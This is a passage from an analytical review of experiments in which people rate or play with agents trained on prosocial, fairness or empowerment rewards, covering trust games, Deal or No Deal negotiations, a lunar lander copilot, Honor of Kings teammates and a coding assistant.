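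The moderate agent had to choose without seeing the participant's choice. It had trained against the other two agents, one of which had reason to send 0 and the other 10, and against a simple program that usually sent 4, 5 or 6. If a partner is equally likely to send 0, 5 or 10, sending 5 minimizes the average distance from 45°. The agent's network also received both players' previous moves, so it could have answered a participant's first transfer with a similar one in the second round. The moderate agent therefore probably sent about half its tokens at first and may then have roughly reciprocated.

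These details affect what the alignment levels mean. At 45°, an agent under the projection formula tries to maximise the sum of both players' points, while an agent under the penalty, with this weight, tries to make their points equal, which is closer to inequity aversion. Unlike the selfish agent in Coins, which was indifferent to the other player's points, the agent at 0° under the penalty favours outcomes that leave the participant with nothing. It prefers ending with 5 tokens and the participant with 0 to both ending with 10. Participants could not have noticed this difference from its play, because a selfish player would also send nothing in this game.

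Participants may have found all three kinds of move familiar. When Capraro and colleagues had 308 people play the game once with each other, at multipliers from 2 to 10, 22% sent nothing, 19% sent half, 52% sent everything and 6% sent some other amount. Of those who sent half, about a quarter said they wanted to be fair, 22% said they were unsure whether their partner would cooperate, and 16% described a compromise between generosity and self-interest. An observer who sees an agent send 5 tokens could explain the move in any of these ways, and only fairness matches the equality that the agent's reward favoured.

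### What participants knew at the first rating

After reading the rules and passing a test on them, participants in Study 9 read a short description of their co-player, again called Rho. It covered Rho's reward alignment and its autonomy, meaning whether Rho would make its choice without a prompt from them. Participants could continue to the game only after correctly answering two questions about the description.

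In the first round, participants submitted the number of tokens they wanted to send, and the agent took about five seconds to make its own choice. Before seeing the agent's choice or their own score, participants rated the agent on the same four warmth and competence items as in Coins, along with four other qualities. They then saw the result, played the second round, saw its result, and answered the same questions again.

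Participants therefore gave the first warmth rating before they had seen the agent transfer anything. They had only watched it take time to decide and, in half of the conditions, clicked a button to make it start, so everything they knew about its generosity came from the description. The paper's summary that participants both read about the agent and experienced its behaviour is true of the study as a whole, but only the second warmth rating could reflect both.

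### Warmth before and after seeing the agent's moves

The description alone had a clear effect on warmth ratings. On the five-point scale, agents with high alignment averaged 3.08, those with moderate alignment 2.80, and those with low alignment 2.26. Alignment accounted for 9% of the variance in the ratings. McKee and colleagues assigned participants to conditions at random and had each meet only one agent, so neither prior liking for a product nor contrast with other agents can explain the difference.

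This is better evidence for covariation of interests as a cause of warmth than anything in Study 7. In the paper's definition, covariation includes matching intents as well as matching outcomes. At the first rating, the groups differed only in the agent's stated intent, since the rules were the same for everyone and nobody had yet been paid. In Coins, changing the payoffs so that participants gained from some of the selfish agent's pickups hardly altered how warm they judged it to be. Together, the two results suggest that people give more weight to what an agent wants for them than to whether they happen to benefit from what it does.

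Expected earnings could still have affected the ratings, because a participant who reads that an agent values their score can expect more tokens and may like the agent for that. Participants also had to confirm that the system was rewarded for their success just before rating how "well-intentioned" it was, so they could give a high rating simply by repeating what the experimenter had told them. Although the design strongly encourages high ratings, the most aligned agent averaged only 3.08, barely above the middle of the scale. This suggests that many participants doubted the description or didn't think that a reward amounts to a good intention.

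After two rounds, alignment accounted for 31% of the variance in warmth ratings, up from 9%. The differences between the three groups had roughly doubled relative to the spread of ratings within each group. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the gap between high and low alignment grew from 0.82 points to between 1.6 and 1.8, about the size of the gap in the first two Coins studies. The average across all agents stayed near 2.7, so participants probably rated the generous agents as warmer than before and the ungenerous ones as less warm.

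By this calculation, reading about the agent's reward produced about half of the final gap, before participants had seen any tokens transferred. Seeing the agent make two moves added the other half. People evidently treated the description as informative but provisional, which is unsurprising, since a transfer of 10 tokens is harder to fake than a statement about a reward.

Like the Coins studies, this one can't separate the agent's behaviour from the participant's own payoff at this stage. An agent that sends all its tokens gives the participant 50 cents more per round than one that sends none, or a dollar more over two rounds, in a study that paid $3.63 on average. By the second rating, participants had seen how generous the agent was to them, and the same transfers had affected their earnings.

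The researchers also never paired a description with the wrong agent. Every participant who read that Rho valued their outcomes then played with a Rho that had learned to be generous. The second rating therefore doesn't show how people would judge an agent that behaves better or worse than its description. The first rating isn't evidence about trained rewards, because an untrained program with the same description would have received the same rating.

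### The same behaviour with different descriptions

An experiment with a chatbot comes closer to isolating the effect of the description, because all participants talked to the same system. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, told participants beforehand that a mental health support chatbot had caring, manipulative or no motives. The description changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found the chatbot.

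MIT News reported that most people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it, but fewer than half of those told it was manipulative did. People can check a claim of manipulation against what the chatbot writes, and may find nothing wrong. The descriptions also changed how people talked to the chatbot, so the conversations differed even when the system was the same. Such differences could not have affected the first warmth rating in Study 9, because participants had not yet seen the agent do anything they could respond to.

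In both experiments, the name or motive given to an agent had some effect of its own. A developer could therefore raise an agent's warmth ratings a little by telling users it is "prosocial", without changing its training. It is unclear how long this advantage would last if the agent then kept all its tokens, but the large shift after two rounds of Study 9 suggests that behaviour would soon matter more.

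### Warmth ratings and the participants' own transfers

The paper reports that people cooperated more with agents they found warm. Each extra point on the first warmth rating multiplied the odds of sending a token by 1.16, so someone who would otherwise send 5 of their 10 tokens would send about 5.4. In the second round the factor was 1.39, which would raise the number to about 5.8. Competence made no clear difference in the first round and a small one in the second, with a factor of 1.13.

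McKee and colleagues write that initial warmth "predicted" first-round choices, but participants submitted each choice before giving the corresponding rating. Someone who has just sent 8 tokens to a machine has a reason to think well of it, since thinking badly of it could make the choice feel foolish. In the second round, if the moderate agent answered generous participants with larger transfers, their own generosity would also have given them better grounds for calling it warm. The correlations are compatible with warmth leading to cooperation, but the order of events in the experiment doesn't favour that reading over the reverse.

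The trust game run by Samson and Zaleśkiewicz uses a more useful order. Participants first read about a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them", and then decided how many of their 10 tokens to risk before seeing any behaviour. They sent AI agents 6.32 tokens on average after the friendly description and 3.47 after the unfriendly one. Human players received 6.31 and 4.85. AI agents and humans therefore received almost the same amount after the friendly description, but the drop after the unfriendly one was about twice as large for AI agents. The descriptions varied both the label and the stated motive, and the word "opponent" alone might make people cautious. Still, the results show that a sentence about what an agent wants can change what people do with their money as well as how they fill in a questionnaire.

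As in Coins, participants in Study 9 were not asked whether the agent was fair or altruistic. Their answers would have been especially useful here because the moderate agent aimed at equal totals, while the high-alignment agent gave everything away. In comments quoted in the paper, one participant calls the co-player "super nice and trustworthy" and another complains that it "seems cold and not like a team player". Both remarks are about the agent's general goodwill. The moderate agent's lower first rating also fits a judgment of goodwill, since a description suggesting partial concern for the participant should earn a lower rating than one suggesting full concern, even if equal treatment is fairer.

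### Autonomy and competence

Judgments of competence depended instead on whether the system was described as acting on its own. In Study 8, 903 participants read stories in which an AI system either could "take action without needing to be prompted" or had to wait for a person. They rated the system that could act unprompted as more autonomous (3.42 versus 2.80), and people who saw more autonomy also saw more competence. The estimated indirect effect on competence was 0.23 points, two and a half times the indirect effect of the reward description on warmth in Study 7.

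Study 9 varied the agent's autonomy. For half of the participants, the agent began its decision by itself when the round started. The others had to click a button to prompt it, either before or after making their own choice. Participants rated the self-starting agents at 3.68 for competence and the prompted ones at 3.36. The difference remained statistically significant after two rounds, although autonomy then accounted for only about 1% of the variance, down from 2%.

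Participants thought an agent somewhat less capable when they had to click a button to prompt it, though being able to start without a click has little to do with playing well. The researchers used the same three trained agents with and without the button, so each agent's training reward and policy for sending tokens were the same in both cases, and participants had no less to gain from a prompted agent. The agents also took about five seconds to decide in either case.

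## Negotiating agents rewarded for equal outcomes

People in a negotiation can argue, refuse and walk away, whereas participants in the graduated prisoner's dilemma could only decide how many tokens to send. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analysed 583 text-chat negotiations, each between a different person and one of six agents. Three of the agents had learned from a reward for equal outcomes. Participants liked these "fair" agents best, though one agent with a purely selfish reward came fairly close.

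### Dividing books, hats and balls

In the game Deal or No Deal, two players chat to agree on how to divide a few books, hats and balls between them. Each player has their own point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole set. If the players don't reach a deal, both get 0.

Because the players value the items differently, one player's gain isn't always the other's loss. In one conversation that Chawla and colleagues reproduce, the players divided a book, a ball and three hats. The book was worth all 10 points to the participant, while the agent valued the ball at 5, the book at 2 and each hat at 1. The agent took the ball and two hats for 7 points, and the participant took the book and the last hat for 10. The agent could have gained another point by taking the last hat, which was worth nothing to the participant.

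The usual way to train an agent for this game is to train a model to imitate conversations between people, then use reinforcement learning to train a copy of it to score as many points as possible against the original. Chawla and colleagues argue that this produces an agent that never learns to compromise. Nearly 80% of the human conversations end in a deal, so the imitation model tends to agree to almost anything. In one example, it accepts a deal worth 0 points to itself and 8 to the agent in training. An agent that practises against such a partner gains little by conceding, but people often walk away from negotiations with it.

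### A reward for equal points

Chawla and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the reward. They used a formula for inequity aversion that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

reward = own points − a × (partner's lead) − b × (own lead)

A lead is the number of points by which one player is ahead, and it counts as 0 for the player who is behind. The selfish agents had both weights, a and b, set to 0. The fair agents had both set to 0.75, which gives these rewards:

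| Agent's points | Partner's points | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 − 0.75 × 6 = 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 − 0.75 × 3 = 4.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5 |
| 0 (no deal) | 0 (no deal) | 0 | 0 |

The fair reward is higher for 5/5 than for 7/10, although both players do better in the second deal, because the agent's 2 extra points are less than the 2.25-point penalty for its partner's lead. Peysakhovich and Lerer's "fully prosocial" reward, which averages the two players' points, would be 5 for the first deal and 8.5 for the second. In the conversation about the book, 5/5 was impossible because the participant could only get 10 points or none. But when both kinds of deal are available, the fair reward can steer an agent away from the one that is better for both players.

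The formula rewards the agent for its partner's points only when the agent is ahead. In that case, its reward equals a quarter of its own points plus three quarters of its partner's, so a point for the partner raises the reward three times as much as a point for the agent. When the agent is behind, every further point for the partner lowers its reward by 0.75, even if the agent loses no points itself. It does better with no deal than with one that gives it less than three sevenths of its partner's points, such as 2/8. It is therefore reasonable to call the formula "fair", but not "generous".

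### Six agents

The researchers also varied each agent's training partner, reasoning that an agent might learn to compromise just by meeting partners who refuse to give in. They first trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitation model. They then used these two as training partners for four more agents, so that each reward was paired with each of three partners: the imitation model, the fair agent and the selfish agent. Every agent practised for about 16,000 conversations. Any conversation that reached 20 messages ended with 0 points for both sides.

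Each agent's network took in the agent's own goals and the conversation, but not the partner's values. A fair agent therefore could not calculate whether a proposed deal was equal, and had to learn from the rewards in training which sorts of deals tended to be equal.

The participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Each negotiated once, with a randomly chosen agent. They were paid a flat $2 and could win one of 15 lottery prizes of $10, with better odds for those who scored well and made an effort. Points were therefore worth less than in the first Coins study, which paid 10 cents per point.

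### Points and failed negotiations

Each row of this table averages between 90 and 103 conversations, with failed negotiations counted as 0 points for both sides:

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Participant's points | Agent's points | Joint points | Failed negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
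| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 9.7% |

The training partner mattered little for the fair agents but a lot for the selfish agents. Participants earned the least with the selfish agent trained against a fair partner and the most with the selfish agent trained against a selfish partner. That last agent also had the highest joint score of the six agents.

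The selfish agents earned more than the fair agents in negotiations that ended in a deal (6.79 points against 6.28), but more of their negotiations failed, so they gained nothing overall from being selfish. The published figures are somewhat uncertain because in nearly 30% of conversations the agent and the participant entered different final deals, and the researchers worked out by hand what the two had agreed.

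### Satisfaction and liking

After the negotiation, participants answered two questions on five-point scales: "How satisfied are you with the negotiation outcome?" and "How much do you like your opponent?" The last column below leaves out failed negotiations:

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Satisfaction | Liking | Participant's points when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 4.24 | 3.87 | 6.03 |
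| Fair | Fair agent | 4.33 | 3.79 | 6.24 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 4.23 | 3.87 | 5.89 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 3.63 | 2.93 | 5.86 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 3.49 | 3.01 | 6.07 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 3.96 | 3.50 | 6.85 |

Participants liked the fair agents more than the selfish ones (F = 53.95) and were more satisfied after negotiating with them (F = 47.32). Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Chawla and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to participants earning more points on average with the fair agents.

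Earnings explain part of the pattern. Among the selfish agents, participants earned by far the most with the one trained against a selfish partner, and they liked it about half a point more than the other two. But they also earned more with this agent than with any fair agent, and they liked it about 0.35 points less than the fair agents on average. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 for liking, and with groups of this size a gap of 0.35 is unlikely to be due to chance.

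The agent's reward also affected participants' earnings much less than their liking of the agent. By the same kind of calculation, the fair reward raised participants' points by about 0.2 standard deviations and their liking by about 0.6. If liking had risen only in proportion to points, the effect on liking could not have been larger than the effect on points. Failed negotiations, which were 12 percentage points more common with selfish agents, may have annoyed people beyond the points they lost, but they can't account for the whole difference in liking. Even if each failure had lowered a participant's rating from 5 to 1, this would explain only about 0.5 of the 0.7-point gap.

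The conversations probably explain some of the rest. Participants exchanged an average of 4.4 to 4.9 messages with the fair agents. Among the selfish agents, the average was 6.3 for the one trained against a selfish partner, 6.5 for the one trained against a fair partner, and 8.7 for the one trained against the imitation model. Average liking closely follows this order, from the agents that settled quickly, which participants liked most, to the one that haggled longest, which they liked least. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the longer conversations came from harder bargaining, but they did not test whether the conversations affected liking, and six averages can't establish a cause.

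In the sample conversations, a fair agent was easier to negotiate with than a selfish one. One participant offered a fair agent both balls and one of three books, and the agent replied only "deal". It got 4 points and the participant got 8. Another participant offered all four hats to the selfish agent trained against a selfish partner, but the agent also asked for the book, which was worth nothing to it. When the participant offered all the hats and a ball, the agent refused, then asked for the hats and at least one ball. The participant got 7 points, a good result, but the agent was irritating to negotiate with.

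### How a selfish agent learned to concede

The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner conceded more than the other selfish agents because its partner had learned to hold out by training against the compliant imitation model. When both sides held out, the conversation reached 20 messages and the agent got 0, so giving up a hat or a ball to secure a deal raised its reward. The selfish agent trained against a fair partner could keep asking for more and usually get it, because the partner's reward made yielding worthwhile in many situations. This agent later had the most failed negotiations with people.

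Chawla and colleagues also had the agents negotiate with one another, 388 times for each pairing. Two copies of the selfish agent trained against the imitation model averaged only about 1 point each, because they almost never reached a deal. Two copies of the selfish agent trained against a selfish partner averaged almost 6 points each. The fair agents reached deals with the stubborn agents, but on poor terms. When the two agents trained against the imitation model met, the selfish one averaged 8.7 points and the fair one 4.7.

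A selfish reward also has an advantage over the fair one in this game because it gives the agent no reason to hold its partner back. A selfish agent that gets 7 points receives the same reward whether its partner gets 7 or 10, while a fair agent's reward falls from 7 to 4.75 if its partner gets 10 instead of 7. This may partly explain why completed deals with the selfish agent trained against a selfish partner were worth 13.4 points in total, compared with 12.0 to 12.7 for the fair agents. Chawla and colleagues liken the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

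### Whether the agents seemed fair

Nobody asked participants whether they found the fair agents fair, so the ratings don't show that they did. A participant could be satisfied with an outcome while thinking they had beaten an agent that gave in too easily. The participant who left a fair agent with 4 points may well have thought this.

Participants also lacked the information to judge whether a deal was equal. The screen showed what each item was worth to them, but not what it was worth to the agent. One participant offered a selfish agent the only book and asked for the hat and the balls "to make sure we both get 5", evidently assuming that the book was worth 5 points to both of them. It was worth 8 to the agent, which insisted on getting the hat too until the participant walked away and both got 0. The participant clearly wanted an equal deal, but would have misjudged this one even if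 the agent had accepted it.

It is also unclear how equal the fair agents' deals were. In completed deals, they finished between 0.2 and 0.3 points ahead of participants on average. The selfish agent trained against a selfish partner finished 0.3 points behind, so its deals were about as even by this measure. The other two selfish agents finished 0.8 and 1.1 points ahead. Averages can hide unequal deals that cancel out, such as an 8/4 and a 4/8, and the published results don't include the average size of the gap within a deal.

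The fair agents agreed quickly and rarely let a negotiation fail, so "easy to deal with" is a better-supported description of them. Someone unaware of the reward might have called them accommodating, and agents can also be trained to be accommodating without the fair reward.

People may be able to recognise a named negotiating style when the experimenter asks about it. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained agents for the same game to negotiate in styles such as "versatile" or "stubborn". A user described the style, and a language model rewarded the agent when a negotiation matched the description. In a pilot study, 10 users rated an agent trained on their own objective as a significantly better match than an agent trained on a different one. But these users had chosen the objective and were judging the agent as its owners. A person negotiating against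 the agent would not have the description or the same interest in the result.

Researchers in this field rarely ask about fairness. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (2024) lists what they have measured in human tests of negotiating systems, including satisfaction, whether the two sides reached a deal, and how human the system seemed.

### A car seller that aimed for the middle

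Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built an agent that sells a used car. The seller can't accept less than $12,500 and the buyer can't pay more than $13,500, so a price of $13,000 splits the gains equally. The training reward is based on how much the worse-off side gains, so it is highest at an equal split, but it turns negative if the seller gets less than an equal share. The calculation subtracts the $100 that each side is assumed to get if the negotiation fails, so the reward is 400 at $13,000, 200 at $13,200, and −200 at $12,800, which is just as unequal as $13,200 but favours the buyer. Shea and Yu say that this reflects how people care about both fairness and their own gain.

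Thirty people each bought the car once from this agent and once from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model with no special training for the task. The fairness-trained agent's deals were more equal, with an average gap of about $300 between the two sides' gains, compared to about $610 for GPT-4.

In this experiment, unlike in Chawla and colleagues' study, the agent with the fairness reward gave its partner a worse deal. GPT-4 sold the car for $12,702 on average, which left the buyer with $798 of the $1,000. The fairness-trained agent charged $13,032, which left the buyer with $468. If participants had still rated the fairness-trained agent as fairer or more likeable, a good price could not have explained their ratings.

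Shea and Yu did not ask about either. Participants rated how good a negotiator the agent was and how human-like its negotiation was, both out of 5. The fairness-trained agent scored 4.10 for negotiating ability and 3.93 for human-likeness, and GPT-4 scored 3.97 on both. Neither difference was statistically significant. The first question is about competence, and a buyer could reasonably give a high score to a seller that got more money out of them. The researchers also removed conversations in which a participant walked away from a profitable deal, all of which were with GPT-4, so the ratings leave out some of the people most likely to have been unhappy with it.

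### A fairness reward that people did not find fair

In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) asked about fairness in a small experiment on dividing work, which involved no negotiation. A simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating tasks to a participant and a teammate, a program that the participant thought was another person. One version of the robot maximised a reward for efficiency, and the other maximised a reward for fairness, which was highest when the assignments balanced the two teammates' skills and preferences.

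The fairness reward, converted to a seven-point scale, predicted a rating of 7, but six participants gave the fair robot 3.33 on average and the efficient robot 2.67. The efficient robot scored slightly higher, at 4.00 against 3.67, on whether it had been fair in letting people do what they were best at. The designers and the participants meant different things by fairness. Chang and colleagues concluded that skilled participants wanted more of the work they were good at, while the reward gave them less of it to even things out.

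The researchers then changed the reward to give 70% of its weight to efficiency and 30% to equity, which compares how much preferred work each person gets relative to their ability. Seven new participants rated this robot 5.00 for overall fairness, only slightly above the efficient robot's 4.86. The gap was wider for how fairly the robots treated their preferences, at 5.14 against 3.71. Chang and colleagues ran no statistical tests on such small groups, and in the procedure they describe, participants always met the efficient robot first, so they had more practice by the time they met the other one. The first result is still a warning about Chawla and colleagues' fair agents, because a reward can score an allocation as perfectly fair when the people affected by it don't think it is fair.

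Fairness ratings may not distinguish fairness from satisfaction. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of people negotiated with or without a language model's help. Among the 319 who reached a deal and completed the survey, those who had help were 0.44 standard deviations more satisfied with the agreement and rated it 0.40 standard deviations fairer. The two ratings rose by almost the same amount, even though no agent in the experiment had a fairness reward. People might likewise rate a negotiating agent as fairer mainly because they got a better deal.

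### Language-model negotiators

Recent work on training language models to negotiate mostly rewards them for their own side's gains. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an agent trained this way captured more than twice the share of the available surplus that much larger models did. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found that trained sellers often gained at the buyer's expense. In one of its two training settings, the buyer's losses were 88% and 93% of the seller's gains for the two largest models.

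Some researchers now treat an agent's willingness to concede as a fault. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, point out that a friendly assistant may reveal its user's private information or give in at the first sign of resistance. They trained a small model on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, to get more for the user it represents. After training, it opened with an offer below its target price in 78% of negotiations where it was the buyer, up from 3%. From the user's point of view, a fair agent that accepts 4 points out of 10 has done its job badly, even if the other side likes it.

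*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception. It trains agents on negotiation and other social tasks, and rewards each message partly for maintaining the relationship with the other party. Yu and colleagues include this reward because it helps the agent achieve its own goals. A language model supplies both the training rewards and the scores for goal completion, so a high score shows only that a program rated the agent's conversation highly.

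There seems to be no published experiment in which people rated the fairness of a language-model negotiator trained with a fairness reward. Such an experiment could also vary how an agent talks and what it concedes separately, since the two changed together in Chawla and colleagues' study. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance (how hard it pushes its own interests) independently. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to these traits in an AI negotiator as they would in a person.

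## Agents rewarded for what their human partner can achieve

A negotiator often gains at the other side's expense, whereas an assistant or teammate works towards much the same result as the person it helps. But the helper may not know what the person is trying to do, or may do so much that the person has little left to do. Some researchers have therefore rewarded agents for giving a human partner more options, or for helping the partner achieve more than they otherwise would. People generally preferred the resulting agents, but there is less evidence that the agents made them feel more capable or more in control.

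### Counting a person's options

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for a person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can influence what happens next. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach.

They illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. If the person can either stay put or walk through one open door, empowerment (using logarithms to base 2) comes to:

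| Open doors | Places the person can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 1.58 |
| All four | 3 | 1.58 |

The robot does best by opening both B and C, and it doesn't need to know where the person wants to go. A robot that tried to guess the goal might open only B for someone heading to C.

The general definition also covers worlds with chance:

empowerment = the highest possible value of (uncertainty about the final state − uncertainty that remains once the actions are known)

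A door to a random room would give the person more places to end up, but it would add less empowerment than a set of doors that let the person choose among the same rooms.

Empowerment only loosely fits the definition of a prosocial reward term, because it depends on what the other person could do rather than how well they fare, and someone with several options may still choose a bad one.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

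Du and colleagues tested the idea with Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's inputs. It could not see the flags, but it had a record of the player's last 20 inputs. Its reward was:

reward = reward for the landing task + 0.001 × empowerment

Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long during live play, so the researchers simulated ten random sequences of moves from the lander's current state and measured how widely the final positions varied. Because the player and the copilot steered the same lander, this measure could not separate the player's options from the copilot's.

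Twenty people practised alone and then played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the empowerment term. Half of the participants started with each copilot, and nobody knew how the two differed. Participants landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. They then rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"):

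| Statement | Without empowerment | With empowerment | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander's movement | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls from me | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot's actions made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot's assistance increased my performance | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

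The correction multiplies each p-value by about seven, because the survey had seven such statements and one of them might show a difference by chance. Only the statement about making the task easier still shows a significant difference after the correction. The statement about control had the largest gap of the seven, so participants may well have felt more in control, but 20 people were too few to establish this.

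Participants' comments suggest why their answers about control varied. The empowerment copilot steadied the lander, which made it easier to steer towards the flags, but gave participants less control over the side thrusters. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that even this copilot often overrode useful controls. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment term too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover in the air.

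Participants also compared the copilots, saying which they preferred and which had made them more successful. Their answers averaged 4.9 out of 7 in favour of the empowerment copilot, and the most common answer was 7. The two questions had a combined reliability of 0.96, so people who preferred a copilot almost always thought they had done better with it. Participants landed about twice as often with the empowerment copilot, so their preference for it can't be separated from their greater success.

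### Teammates in Honor of Kings

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked people more directly whether an agent made them more able. They used Honor of Kings, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Thirty experienced players first voted on what they wanted from a match. Besides winning, they wanted to earn a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score, take part in team fights, achieve highlights such as killing two opponents in quick succession, and collect resources. The MVP score got more votes than winning.

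The researchers started with Wukong, an existing agent trained to win, and trained it further with a reward based on the four personal goals:

human gain = what the player goes on to achieve − what the player would be expected to achieve with the original agent

Suppose a player is expected to collect 5 more points towards these goals with the original agent. If the player collects 7 with the new one, the gain is 2. If the player collects 5 or fewer, the agent gets no credit. The researchers subtract the expected points because a good player achieves a lot without help. When they added the player's points to the agent's reward without subtracting anything, the agent followed its partner around for the whole match and its team won far less often. The human-gain agent kept its original reward for winning, but the human part of its training signal had twice the weight. Its partner during training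 was a program that stood in for a human player.

The 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates. The teammates were either the original agents or the human-gain agents, and participants were not told which. After each match, they gave ratings from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"):

| | Top 30%: original | Top 30%: human gain | Top 1%: original | Top 1%: human gain |
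|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 34% | 30% | 52% | 46.7% |
| MVP score | 7.44 | 9.1 | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Highlights | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Reasonable behaviour | 2.03 | 3.60 | 2.81 | 4.06 |
| Enhanced my abilities | 2.10 | 3.50 | 2.94 | 4.14 |
| Gaming experience | 2.40 | 4.01 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Overall preference | 2.65 | 3.95 | 3.06 | 4.19 |

Players rated how far the agent "enhances your abilities to achieve your individual goals", with 3 meaning no effect, 4 slight enhancement, and 2 slight reduction. The top 1% thus felt slightly more able with the human-gain agents, and the other players' ratings fell between no effect and slight enhancement. With the original agents, the less skilled players felt slightly less able. This is reasonably good evidence that people noticed the help, although Gao and colleagues did not ask about control.

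Participants rated the human-gain agents higher even though they won slightly fewer matches with them. They received $5 per match and another $2 for a win, so the lower win rates cost them about 10 cents per match. The drop could be chance, since it amounts to only six or eight wins out of 150 matches if each group played equally often with both kinds of agent. Either way, the higher ratings did not come from winning or from money. They could still have come from the participants' own gain, because their MVP scores rose and they had said they cared more about those scores than about winning.

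The instructions may have widened the gap. Gao and colleagues told all participants that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, but only the human-gain agents had learned to do this. Participants with the original agents often didn't get the help they were promised, so they may have judged those agents more harshly. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by McKee and colleagues, the description always matched the agent.

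Some participants commented on more than the agents' usefulness. One wrote that the human-gain agents "proactively considered my in-game needs", and another wrote that the original agents left them "feeling isolated and undervalued". These remarks resemble judgments of warmth, which none of the four rating questions measured.

### A coding assistant that stops early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied empowerment to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often suggest a large block of code that contains a wrong assumption, which the programmer must find and fix. Ellis and colleagues reason that a person typing predictable code has little influence on how the program turns out, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

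The researchers train the assistant without a reward. They cut a finished program at a random point and have a language model estimate how likely the following text is. They keep the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that stretch and stop. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying them one after another gives 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.036. The user study used a threshold of one sixteenth (about 0.06), so the assistant would learn to write the first three pieces. The finished programs came from another language model, so the assistant learned what is predictable without any data from human programmers.

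Eighteen people worked on a programming problem alone for up to 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Fourteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). Eleven (61%) found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Seventeen said they had to delete its work less often.

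The questionnaire had no question about whether participants felt more in control or more able, so the study shows only that they preferred the assistant. They may have preferred it because it made fewer and shorter suggestions. It made about 208 per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and they were about half as long. Participants rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from both assistants, which probably made fewer, shorter ones more welcome. To rule out this explanation, participants would have to try an assistant that is equally brief but stops at arbitrary points. Ellis and colleagues made comparisons of this kind only with simulated programmers.

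### What help on a shared task says about motive

In Coins, an agent that leaves the participant's coin alone gives up a point, which is some evidence that it isn't only trying to collect points. The lunar lander's copilot gives up nothing when it helps the player land, because it receives the landing reward too, and the coding assistant has no score to lose. A participant who finds either of them helpful learns that it is good at the task, but not whether it would still help if that meant giving something up.

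Honor of Kings is a partial exception because teammates compete for some resources. In one match that Gao and colleagues describe, the human-gain agent left a monster for the participant to kill, while the original agent competed for it. Participants could see leaving the monster as generous. But a stronger teammate also helps the team, so an agent rewarded only for winning might sometimes do the same.

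Participants found the human-gain agents' behaviour much more reasonable than that of agents trained purely to win, whereas in Coins the prosocial agents seemed slightly less competent than the selfish ones. The shared goal may also explain this difference, because people expect a teammate to help and so have less reason to mistake help for incompetence.

### Cars that consider another driver's goals

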